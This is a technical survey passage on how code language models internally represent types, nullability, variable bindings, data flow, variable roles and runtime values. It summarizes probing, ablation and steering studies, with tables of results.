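In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) searched Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B for attention heads that bring a declared type to a variable's name. A head qualified only if the name gave its highest attention weight to the type in every Python, Java and Go test program. They report such heads in the middle layers of all three models.

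These heads cannot rely on attending one token back, because Java puts the type before the name (`int x`), while Python and Go put it after (`x: int` and `x int`). The causal mask prevents the first `x` in Python or Go from attending to the type that follows it, so the head must act at a later `x`. Earlier layers therefore have to handle the different word orders before one head can work for all three languages.

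North and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each language to predict the type from the hidden state at the variable's name. On the two languages it was not trained on, each classifier was 95–100% accurate for Llama 2 and GPT-J and 72–99% accurate for Pythia. Because the classifiers had a hidden layer, these results do not show that the type is linearly readable.

When the researchers set the outputs of the type-carrying heads to zero, accuracy across languages fell to 20–75%. The results within each language, where accuracy had been 100%, were less uniform:

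| Accuracy without the heads | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 98% | 91% |

The shared heads therefore supply much of the information the classifiers read, while Java and Go code mostly produces other signals in the vector. North and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that models might translate other languages into something like Python in their early layers.

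Part of the transfer could come from simple copying. The word `int` is the same in all three languages, so a head that copies it would help a classifier in each. Strings are a harder test, because the languages call them `str`, `String` and `string`. The experiment also measured only the classifiers' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models themselves gave worse answers without the heads.

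### Restoring correct predictions by steering

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, did measure the models' answers. They hid one type annotation in real Python and TypeScript programs and kept the cases where the model filled it in correctly. Then they changed the program without changing its meaning, by renaming variables or types or deleting other annotations, until the model made a mistake. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

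At each layer, the steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the original and the changed programs:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l(p_i^{+}) - h^l(p_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $p_i^{+}$ is the original program, $p_i^{-}$ is the changed one, and *h* is the vector of the last token before the type. Lucchetti and Guha added these vectors at five neighboring layers while the model processed new programs it had got wrong. In TypeScript, this corrected 50–60% of the errors when the programs contained all kinds of changes, and up to 80% when only types had been renamed. Steering worked best in the later middle layers of all five models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

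An earlier version of the study, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact rates for two of the models. Lucchetti and Guha steered StarCoderBase-1B at layers 10–14 of 24 and StarCoderBase-7B at layers 19–23 of 42, close to the relative depth where Gorgone and Carcassi's probes peaked. The table shows the share of errors that steering corrected in Python.

| Change to the program | 1B, steered | 1B, random vector | 7B, steered | 7B, random vector |
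|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Delete annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| All of these | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

Steering was least effective when variables had been renamed, and in the smaller model it barely beat a random vector. It is therefore not a general fix for models' reliance on names.

Each vector is the same for every program, whether the missing type is `int`, `str` or a class the programmer has defined. The vector cannot contain the answer, so the model must still get the type from the program. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the vector activates a type-prediction mechanism that the changes had left inactive. Giving the model two examples in the prompt almost always worked less well than using the vector.

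This is strong evidence that the changed programs still contain usable type information. However, all the test cases were errors, so the experiment did not measure how many correct answers steering would make wrong. A vector from an unrelated task would also have been a stricter control than a random one, as Shih and colleagues' experiment with past tenses showed.

Among the remaining errors, models often predicted a type that was correct but imprecise, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. Steering worked less well where such answers were common (correlation −0.69), so it seems to help the model find a valid type but not a more precise one.

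### Nullability

In the program with `pages`, nullability reaches `n` by the same route as the type. Attention only has to start from `None` in line 4 instead of `474` in line 3. But nullability can also change between two uses of a variable:

```python
if n is not None:
    print(n + 1)
```

The first `n` can be `None` and the second cannot. To get both right, a probe needs information about the condition.

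Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025) studied how language models represent nullability. They wrote 15 short programs that test whether a model can follow nullability through code, and had models of different sizes complete them at different stages of training. The models first learned to handle nullable values in a local scope, where they met many of the Python type checker's requirements. They began to follow nullability across a program only later.

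This order matches the number of attention steps each case needs. A local `n = None` can reach a later `n` in two blocks, while a `None` returned by another function needs at least three by the route described above. But training data may explain the order just as well. Code such as `if n is not None:` is very common, and a model can learn to continue it without tracking where the `None` came from.

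The researchers also trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict, wherever a program reads a variable, whether that variable is nullable, and used its predictions to mark the variables in the program's text. The signal became clearer in larger models and with longer training. The models' ability to complete the programs improved over the same range, so they may be using the signal, but many other abilities also improve with size and training.

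### Do the languages share one type representation?

The studies support different parts of this claim. Gorgone and Carcassi show that one direction can separate argument types in both Python and Java. North and colleagues show that the same heads carry declared types in three languages.

Lucchetti and Guha found that steering vectors from Python and TypeScript each also work in the other language. In StarCoderBase-1B, the TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the errors from renamed types in Python, compared with 90% for the Python vector. For programs with all kinds of changes, the rates were 27% and 36%. Because each vector is the same for all types, this shows that the model shares a signal for the task of predicting a type across the two languages, but not that it represents `int` or `str` the same way in both.

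Findings about individual neurons are consistent with the idea that languages share the most in the middle layers. Kargaran and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly in the bottom layers, though those exclusive to one programming language tended to be in the top layers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* classifies fewer than 0.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons as specific to one language. That figure is weak evidence of how much the languages share, because the method considers only the top 1% of neurons.

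The best evidence from current models concerns whole functions. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, gave models a description of a function to write, then blocked attention to the description, so the models had to use what they had stored at the tokens after it. The researchers changed this stored information by adding the average difference between two functions, calculated only from prompts for other programming languages.

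Three models released in 2026 (Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 4) then generally wrote the new function in the language the prompt requested. The changes worked almost as well as those calculated from the same language. They did not work in the older Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on little code.

Christensen and colleagues used only four programming tasks, and the prompts described each function in the same English words for every language, which probably made the transfer easier. They also edited the keys and values that attention reads, not the residual stream. A researcher could still adapt their method to types by calculating the difference between `int` and `str` from Python programs, adding it while a model processes a Java program, and checking whether the model then declares a `String`.

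## Where variable bindings, data flow and variable roles become readable

A model can often guess a variable's type from its name. The name helps less with the variable's value, which may come through a chain of assignments:

```python
1  a = 7
2  b = a
3  c = b
4  print(c)
```

To find out what line 4 prints, the model has to connect each name with its value, which researchers call variable binding.

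### Following the chain

Attention can carry the 7 to line 4 one assignment at a time.

| Block | What attention does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The token on the right of each equals sign copies the name on the left | `7` carries the name `a`, `a` in line 2 carries `b`, and `b` in line 3 carries `c` |
| 2 | `a` in line 2 attends to the vector that carries the name `a` | Line 2 now holds `b` and 7 |
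| 3 | `b` in line 3 attends to the vector that carries the name `b` | Line 3 now holds `c` and 7 |
| 4 | `c` in line 4 attends to the vector that carries the name `c` | Line 4 now holds 7 |

By this route, a chain of *n* assignments needs *n* + 1 blocks.

A faster route copies names as well as values. In block 2, while line 2 copies the 7, `b` in line 3 can copy the name `a` from line 2, and `c` in line 4 can copy the name `b` from line 3. In block 3, `c` attends to the vector that carries the name `b`, which is in line 2 and already contains the 7, so three blocks are enough. With *k* blocks, the model can follow $2^{k-1} - 1$ assignments, so each further block roughly doubles the number, to 7 in four blocks and 15 in five. Longer chains need more layers by either route, but how many more depends on which route the model has learned.

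*Assign and Add* (2026) reports the two basic steps in a small transformer that looks up two variables and adds their values. In layer 1, constants attend to the variable just before them, and the final equals sign attends to the two variables it has to add. In layer 2, the equals sign finds the right constants by matching the variable names copied in layer 1.

### A transformer trained on assignment chains

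In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or an earlier variable to a one-letter variable, and the last line, such as `#c:`, asks for a variable's value. The answer is one to four assignments away. The other lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off from the correct chain.

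The model learned the task in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200–14,000 | up to 56% | Copied the number in line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | over 99.9% at the end | Followed the chain |

Copying from line 1 often works because long chains tend to start there. Training runs with five other random seeds went through the same phases.

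To trace the value through the fully trained model, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched individual hidden states from the changed run into the original run. When the answer was not in the first two lines, the digit moved along the right-hand sides of the chain in layers 6 to 9. It reached the queried variable by layer 10 and then moved to the colon, where the model gives its answer.

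Patching single attention heads showed which ones move the digit. Heads 6.5 (head 5 of layer 6) and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 handle the first step along the chain. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handle the next two steps, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 bring the digit to the last token. Head 8.3 works on two steps, so the model seems to represent a binding in a similar way at both.

Wu and colleagues also found that the right-hand tokens store names and numbers in different directions. They used sparse linear classifiers to select 10 directions for the number and 26 for the name at the input to layer 6. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This is good evidence for the first step in the table above, where `7` also carries the name `a`.

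The model kept the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer is in line 1, the first layer usually copies the digit to the final colon, and the model uses the slower mechanism only when the shortcut would fail. The value of the queried variable therefore reaches the same token at the start of the network in some programs and at the end in others. A layer curve averaged over all programs would rise twice and describe neither group well. The shortcut also makes the model sensitive to program length. With the answer in line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 or longer than 17 lines, but with the answer further down it stayed high from 2 to 25 lines.

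It is less clear how the model follows long chains. With four assignments, patching could trace the digit only as far as the second right-hand side. Yet the model was accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer was not in the first two lines. At one assignment per block, this would take 14 blocks, but the model has only 12. It may therefore use something like the faster route, which would also let the value skip some right-hand sides. But in a program of the usual length, a chain of 13 leaves only three lines for distractors, so the model has few other numbers to choose from.

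### A probe in the wrong place

Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the value of every variable from the line break at the end of each line. The probes did best at layer 6, where they gave the right value for only 31% of the assigned variables and the complete state of the program 9% of the time. At layer 1, they gave the right value for 21% of the assigned variables. The model answers almost every question correctly, but these probes alone would suggest that it barely keeps track of its variables.

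One proposed explanation is that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. The causal mask limits this explanation. Because the query comes last, the vectors in the first 16 lines can't depend on which variable it names, so the model can pick out the relevant chain only at the final tokens. More likely, each value stays on the right-hand side of its own line, because nothing in the task requires the model to collect all the values at a line break.

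### Binding heads in larger models

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked for binding heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For every head, they measured the average attention from a variable's use to its definition across many programs. A few heads had unusually high averages in both Python and JavaScript. Zhao and Du then hid one use of a variable in real code, as in `return a + <VAR>`, and had the models fill in the name. The table compares accuracy after disabling the top eight heads with accuracy after disabling eight random ones.

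| Model and language | All heads | Without the top 8 | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 33.5% | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama, JavaScript | 30.4% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, Python | 89.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 86.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

The selected heads matter more than the random ones in all four cases. But Qwen still fills in most names without the selected heads, so it must have other ways to do the task. For Llama on Python, the random heads account for more than half of the drop.

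The selection method can also favor heads that don't track assignments, because at a visible `b`, a head can score highly just by attending to the earlier `b`. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) shows how attention patterns can mislead in a task where models had to name the city assigned to a person. The Pythia heads selected for attending to the right city hurt performance, and they mainly attended to the start of the text. Ignoring such heads helped the researchers find the real circuit in Pythia, but in the model OLMo, heads of this type were the real circuit.

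Zhao and Du also fine-tuned the models with an added objective that rewards the top eight heads for attending to definitions. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that directing more attention to definitions helps, but not that the original models relied on such attention to the same extent.

They also found that the hidden states of 26 one-letter variables form a separate cluster for each letter at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. This provides little evidence about binding, because each hidden state comes from the letter's own token, which the embedding already identifies at layer 0.

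Zhao and Du also predict that models learn to attend to the previous link in a chain before they learn to attend to the value at its start. In Pythia-1.4B, an attention head selected for its behavior at the end of training followed this order on English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". On code, the pattern formed later and remained weaker. The experiment used only three checkpoints, so it shows the order only roughly.

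### Data-flow edges

Binding experiments test for a variable's value, while a data-flow test checks only whether the value at one token comes from another. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared two encoders trained on the same data. RoCoder is a transformer, while CodeSSM replaces attention with long convolutions that run over the text in both directions. The test classified the relation between two occurrences of variables as "no edge", "comes from" or "computed from".

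The method, DirectProbe, groups pairs of token vectors into clusters instead of training a classifier. Each pair starts as its own cluster. DirectProbe then merges neighboring clusters that have the same label, as long as the merged cluster does not overlap with one that has another label. It gives each new pair the label of the nearest cluster.

CodeSSM did best at layer 8 of 12. RoCoder did about as well in the early layers but fell behind in the deeper ones, and its performance declined toward the last layers. CodeSSM also worked on programs of up to 8,000 tokens, although it was trained on texts of at most 256. In one example, more than 1,000 tokens separate the two ends of an edge.

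These results don't give a depth at which data flow becomes linearly readable. One label can occupy several separate clusters, which a linear probe could not always separate from the other labels. Data flow was also the one task where Troshin and Chirkova's nonlinear probe clearly outperformed the linear one. In both encoders, every token can attend to the whole program, so their curves may not apply to decoder-only models.

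### Eleven variable roles

A variable's role depends on the whole pattern of its assignments. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that detect all eleven of Sajaniemi's roles from a program's syntax, control flow and data flow. They applied the rules to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and found a role for about 1.7 million of the 3.5 million variables. The last column compares the rules with a human annotator on 660 selected variables.

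| Role | What the variable does | Number found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | 1,299,987 | 0.70 |
| Temporary | Holds a value briefly | 254,441 | 0.69 |
| Container | Stores elements that the program adds or removes | 88,712 | 0.77 |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | 41,686 | 0.88 |
| Stepper | Runs through a predictable sequence | 37,006 | 0.72 |
| Most-recent holder | Keeps the latest value | 10,834 | 0.55 |
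| One-way flag | Has two possible values and changes at most once | 7,197 | 0.89 |
| Gatherer | Combines individual values | 4,794 | 0.80 |
| Most-wanted holder | Keeps the best value so far | 1,499 | 0.95 |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements | 747 | 0.87 |
| Follower | Takes its values from another changing variable | 724 | 0.86 |

For the probes, the researchers paired each variable that has a given role with a similar variable that lacks it, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration. The test set contains 4,238 such pairs. Without this pairing, a probe could score well on rare roles by detecting the language or length of the code.

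Vasson and colleagues trained linear probes on five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They probed four layers of each, such as layers 8, 16, 21 and 27 of Llama, and did the same with the output of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The table gives the range of averages across the five models.

| What the probe reads | AUC on matched pairs | Original ranked above its edited copy |
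|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

A single SAE feature detects roles poorly, but 64 together do almost as well as the full reconstruction. On the edited programs, even the full reconstruction ranked 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points fewer pairs correctly than the hidden state did. SAE training rewards an accurate copy of the whole vector, so the reconstruction can lose a small component that distinguishes two roles.

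The hidden-state probes also beat baselines that read only the variable's name or the text before the readout position, though sometimes by a small margin. For most-wanted holders, average precision was 0.95 for the probe and 0.90 for the text baseline, where chance is 0.5. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the AUC by at most 1.7 points. The programming language made more difference, as the AUC for steppers was 0.972 in Python and only 0.682 in JavaScript.

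### Edits that change the role

The last column of the table comes from a harder test. The researchers made 1,698 edits that remove a variable's role but leave most of the program unchanged, such as replacing `total += result` with `total = result`. A language model reviewed the edits. The probe scored the original higher than the edited copy in 81–88% of cases, compared with 75% for the text baseline.

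Yet when the same probes were used to classify whether the role was present, they wrongly labeled 68–71% of the edited programs as containing it. A probe can rank an original above its edited copy and still misclassify the copy. For example, if scores above 0 count as "gatherer", an original scoring 2.0 and a copy scoring 1.2 are in the right order, but both get the label. The edit removes only part of the evidence, because the variable's name, its starting value of 0 and the loop still suggest a gatherer. The probes therefore respond to the role, but they also rely heavily on the code that usually surrounds it.

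The models themselves were worse at naming roles. In a separate test with definitions and eight examples in the prompt, the best of twelve models, Gemma 3 27B, judged 72% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The effect of the readout position

These results depended heavily on which token was probed. Vasson and colleagues trained separate probes at three token positions, in the second of each model's four layers, and tested them on the edited programs. The inserted reference is a new mention of the variable, such as `print(total)`, placed right after the statement or loop header in question.

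| Readout position | Original ranked above its edited copy |
|---|---|
| The variable's own token | 49.5–59.4% |
| End of the statement | 79.0–91.5% |
| Inserted reference | 85.6–92.0% |

The causal mask explains the poor result at the variable's own token. If an edit changes only the text after the first `total` in `total = total + x`, the vector at that token stays the same, so the probe gives both programs the same score. A tie counts as half correct, so the expected result is 50%. The somewhat higher figures probably come from edits that change earlier text, such as the condition before an assignment.

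Reading out at the end of the statement is an important control, because inserting `print(total)` changes the program and might prompt the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't. Most of the signal is present without the insertion. The insertion is still useful in practice because the readout token is then always the variable's name.

A poor readout position can easily pass for late emergence. The following accuracies for an invented model with 32 blocks show how (guessing gives 50% in every row):

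| Position and test | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token, ordinary programs | 55% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Own token, original against edited copy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| End of statement, original against edited copy | 75% | 90% | 90% | 88% |

In the first row, the probe detects only the model's prediction of the rest of the line, so the result is not evidence that roles emerge in the last third of the network. The second row confirms that the probe is detecting a prediction, because the prediction is the same for both versions of the program. At the end of the statement, a probe can read the role by layer 16.

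The same effect can occur when information reaches a token only in late layers, as in the string-closing circuit. On assignment chains that the line-1 shortcut can't solve, a probe at the final colon would probably detect the answer only in the last layers.

Vasson and colleagues compared token positions at only one layer per model and averaged their other results over four layers. Their data therefore show that variable roles are readable, and from which tokens, but not at what depth they become readable.

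### Steering roles

To test whether role directions influence the code a model writes, Vasson and colleagues steered the three Gemma models along SAE features while the models solved short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a direction rarely produced the corresponding role. When the reference solution contained the role and the model's own solution did not, steering introduced it in 10–19% of tasks at best.

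Removing a direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream made roles disappear much more often, but mostly from programs that no longer worked:

| Model | Role disappeared | New program passed the tests | Both old and new program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

A damaged program can lose its accumulator simply because it has lost its loop. Removing directions changed a variable's role while the program still passed its tests only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than random SAE features did. For adding directions, the difference was 0.9 to 1.9 points. All six confidence intervals include zero.

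All six cases the researchers drew at random failed the tests. In an example they selected, steering toward a most-wanted holder turned a function that only returned 0 into a working search for the most frequent element.

They also compared SAE directions with the probes' directions, choosing a steering strength that did not reduce the number of correct programs on calibration tasks. For ten of the eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero. In the remaining one, the probe's direction introduced a most-wanted holder in three of five tasks and the SAE's in four, compared with one for a random direction in the residual stream. In each of these three conditions, only one program passed the tests. Five tasks are too few to rule out a useful effect, but the results give no sign that the role directions work better than a random one.

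## Where runtime values become readable

A model can often infer a variable's role from a few familiar lines, but it has to add 2 and 3 to compute that `total` is 5 in line 5 of the example function. Researchers have tested whether models' vectors contain such computed values, first on a toy language and then layer by layer on short Python programs.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used programs that steer a robot across an 8-by-8 grid. The programs have no loops or conditions, only instructions to move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. Before each program, the training text included five starting grids and the final grid for each, but no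 intermediate grids. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

The researchers executed each program as the model wrote it. They trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The scores below are geometric means of the three accuracies, in percent.

| Predictor | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
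|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| True current state, assuming no change | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the strongest probe beats the last row, and only two steps ahead, where its margin is 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model encodes operations it has not yet written. The evidence is weak because the prompt also contains the final grids, which reveal part of the future state.

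If the vectors recorded only the starting grid and the operations so far, a strong probe could still predict the robot's state by learning to execute the operations itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the vectors but changed what the operations mean. One version swaps the left and right turns, and the other gives all five operations new meanings, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward. They then executed the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the vectors held only a record of operations, the new probes should be as accurate as the original ones.

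For the current state, the strongest probe's score fell from 82.3 to 80.6 with the swapped turns and to 76.1 with the new meanings. The linear probe's score fell from 63.2 to 57.3 and 53.1, respectively.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two flaws in this test. The final grids in the prompt reveal the real rules, and in the second version, picking up a marker turned the robot, which made the new states harder for any model to predict. They repeated the experiment with random programs, removed the final grids, and exchanged only the meanings of the three movement operations. Nonlinear probes still did better with the real rules, by 12 to 15 points for states 6 to 10 operations into a program and by 4 to 7 points for earlier and later states, which the model had never seen as a final grid.

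When they swapped only the two turns, the advantage disappeared. They attribute this to the two sets of states being similar, since the swap usually just mirrors the robot's path. But if so, the small drop from the same swap in the first study may have come from the final grids. The evidence that the model tracks the robot therefore comes mainly from exchanging all three movements. Both studies averaged the hidden states over all layers, so they don't show at what depth this tracking happens.

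### Decoding a value without the code

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of reading the same vector at every layer. They generated 24,300 Python programs, 4,050 in each of six groups. The programs pass a value along unchanged, do arithmetic, choose a branch, call nested functions, or update variables repeatedly, either in a loop or in separate statements. Every answer is a single digit. Each prompt ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, which the model must continue.

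The readout position is the quotation mark at the end of the prompt. It is the same token in every prompt, so its embedding contains nothing about the answer, and it comes after both the program and the name of the variable. Wu and colleagues had read values from line breaks, where their model did not yet have information about which variable mattered.

The first readout is a linear probe. The second, context-stripped decoding, is a form of activation patching:

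1. Run the full prompt and save the last token's vector after layer *l*.
2. Run a second prompt that contains only the comment, without the program.
3. Overwrite the last token's vector after layer *l* with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Subtract the scores that the comment produces on its own, and take the digit with the highest result.

The last step is necessary because the comment alone favors the digit 1. The most likely digit was typically about 15 times as probable as the least likely one.

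The method builds on *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which inserted vectors into new prompts to find out what the vectors encode. *Patchscopes* warns that the remaining layers can add information the vector did not contain. Because the new prompt omits the code, anything specific to the program has to come from the vector, but the vector might hold an unfinished calculation, such as "4, add 1", that later layers complete.

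If *t* is the right digit, the two landmarks are

$$\text{first readable layer} = \min\{\,l : \text{probe}_l = t\,\}$$

$$\text{first usable layer} = \min\{\,l : \text{probe}_l = t \text{ and } \text{stripped}_l = t\,\}$$

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 blocks, the answer became usable an average of 10.7 layers, or 38% of the depth, after it became readable. Across sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth. With the models pooled, the first readable layer was at 10% to 19% of the depth, depending on the group, and the first usable layer was at 42% to 52%.

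The gap can't be negative, because the second condition includes the first, so even pure noise would produce a positive average gap. If both readouts guessed among ten digits, independently of each other and at each of 28 layers, they would be right together at some layer in 25% of programs, and the average gap in those programs would be 6.7 layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the readouts were right together in about two-thirds of programs, so guessing can't explain the result. But the 10.7-layer gap should still be compared with the gap that guessing would produce, rather than with zero.

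The order in which the two readouts succeed is better evidence, because the definitions do not determine it. The probe was right no later than context-stripped decoding in 74.2% of programs, compared with about 53% expected from guessing. Some of this difference may come from training. The probe can learn which digits are common in a group of programs, while context-stripped decoding is untrained and subtracts the comment's bias toward certain digits.

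### How much of the first landmark is luck

The first readable layer is open to the lucky guesses described earlier. Even within ten layers, independent guesses among ten equally likely digits succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

The table compares this with the stricter rules:

| Requirement | Chance of meeting it within ten layers |
|---|---|
| One correct layer | 65% |
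| Two in a row | 8% |
| Three in a row | 0.7% |

When Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row, the average gap stayed at around 10 layers, so isolated lucky guesses do not account for it. Of the programs that had a usable layer under the original rule, 83.9% still had one when two layers were required, and 74.6% when three were required.

The stricter rule doesn't help against a probe that makes the same guess at every layer. If the answer is 3 in a fifth of a group's programs, a probe that always predicts 3 is correct for that fifth at every layer. The answers in the six groups are unevenly distributed, and each probe was trained on programs from the same group it was tested on.

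The paper's reliability checks suggest that early probes use clues to the answer. Across the 96 combinations of model and group, average accuracy in the first 15% of layers was between 20% and 72%. Uniform guessing would put the first correct layer of a 28-layer model at 27% of the depth on average, later than the observed 10% to 19%. The early vectors must therefore contain information correlated with the answer, but it need not be a computed value. Attention can move digits from the code to the last token within one or two blocks. In programs that only pass a value along, the answer is one of those digits, and this group had the earliest first readable layer.

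The rule for identifying a program's first readable layer is lenient, as programs with nested calls show. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 94.1% of these programs have a first readable layer, although no single layer's probe was right about more than 72.2% of them.

Other checks are more reassuring. The probability that the probe gives to the right digit starts near 10% and rises through the layers around the average first landmark. Training the probes longer did not change the shape of the curve. So the landmark seems to mark the start of a real increase, well before the layer at which a probe can read most answers. The paper's narrow confidence intervals, at most ±0.5% of the depth for each landmark, measure only the uncertainty from the choice of programs and do not account for this bias.

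### What happens during the gap

Chen and colleagues call the gap "brewing" and describe it as the time in which an answer that is already present becomes usable. The model could also still be collecting information from the code during this time. One of their validity checks supports this second reading. They kept the full prompt but blocked attention from the comment to the code after a given layer. The resulting accuracy curve closely matched the one from context-stripped decoding, with a correlation of 0.978. If the early vectors contained a finished answer that only needed converting, blocking access to the code should have had little effect on accuracy.

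*All for One* (2025) found a similar order in mental arithmetic. The last token receives information from the other tokens in a few middle layers, and the meaningful computation happens at that token in very late layers.

Some early vectors do seem to contain an answer, however. Chen and colleagues took programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got wrong and whose answer was readable but never usable. They mixed the vector from the first readable layer into the residual stream near the end of the network, with a weight of 30%. Depending on the group, this corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers and preserved 84% to 100% of the correct answers in a comparison set. Mixing in a vector from an equally early layer where the probe was wrong would have been a useful further control.

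A vector from the first usable layer often raises the score of the right digit more than that of any other digit, but not enough for the model to write it. In another test, they inserted vectors into the comment `# The value of x is "` and let the model choose any token in its vocabulary. The model wrote the right digit in 3% to 18% of cases with vectors from before the first usable layer, and in 20% to 44% with vectors from that layer. An increase is unsurprising, since the comment is almost the same as the one that defines the landmark.

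### Four ways an answer can develop

Chen and colleagues sorted the programs with a readable answer into four outcomes:

- **Resolved:** the answer became usable, and the model's output was right.
- **Overprocessed:** the answer became usable, but the output was wrong.
- **Misresolved:** the answer never became usable, and context-stripped decoding settled on a wrong digit, with an average probability of at least 50% over the last quarter of the layers.
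- **Unresolved:** the answer never became usable, and no digit reached 50%.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent. The last column is the share of all programs in the group whose answer was never readable. The other columns exclude these programs.

| Group | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved | Never readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value passed along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
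| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 | 4.3 |
| Branches | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Nested calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 | 5.9 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 | 1.6 |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 | 1.6 |

A model can give the right answer without reaching the second landmark, a usable layer. It answered correctly on 17.7% of the programs without one, compared with 10% for guessing. Among those programs, it was correct on 41.1% of the ones where the answer was readable. In the full prompt, later layers can still attend to the code, so a correct answer doesn't require a vector that works without it.

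The term "overprocessed" implies that later layers spoil a good answer. To test this, the researchers took the vector from the first usable layer and mixed it back in two layers later. This corrected 47.8% of the wrong answers on average. In arithmetic, it corrected 39.6% of the wrong answers but also spoiled 40% of the right answers in a control group of 25 programs.

They also used the logit lens on 84 overprocessed programs to look for the point at which the wrong digit finally overtakes the right one. They found such a point in 82 programs, most often in the last six layers. Attention was mainly responsible in 53 of these programs and the feed-forward part in 29. In the 53 programs, removing what attention wrote in favor of the wrong digit corrected 17% of the answers, while removing a random direction corrected none. The feed-forward part was responsible more often in Llama and DeepSeek-Coder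 models, so the change in late layers is common but has no single mechanism.

### Arithmetic and nested calls

More arithmetic steps and deeper nesting both lower accuracy, but Chen and colleagues argue that they do so at different stages. The first two rows below use their figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the third is the first divided by the second.

| | Arithmetic, 2 steps | Arithmetic, 4 steps | Calls, depth 1 | Calls, depth 3 |
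|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 42.6% | 12.6% | 61.1% | 2.5% |
| Usable at some layer | 68% | 60% | about 79% | about 40% |
| Resolved, as a share of usable | 63% | 21% | 77% | 6% |

With more arithmetic steps, the answer becomes usable almost as often as with fewer, but the model loses it more often afterward. With deeper calls, the answer becomes usable only half as often. This fits the attention routes described earlier for types and assignments, where each additional function or assignment can require another block.

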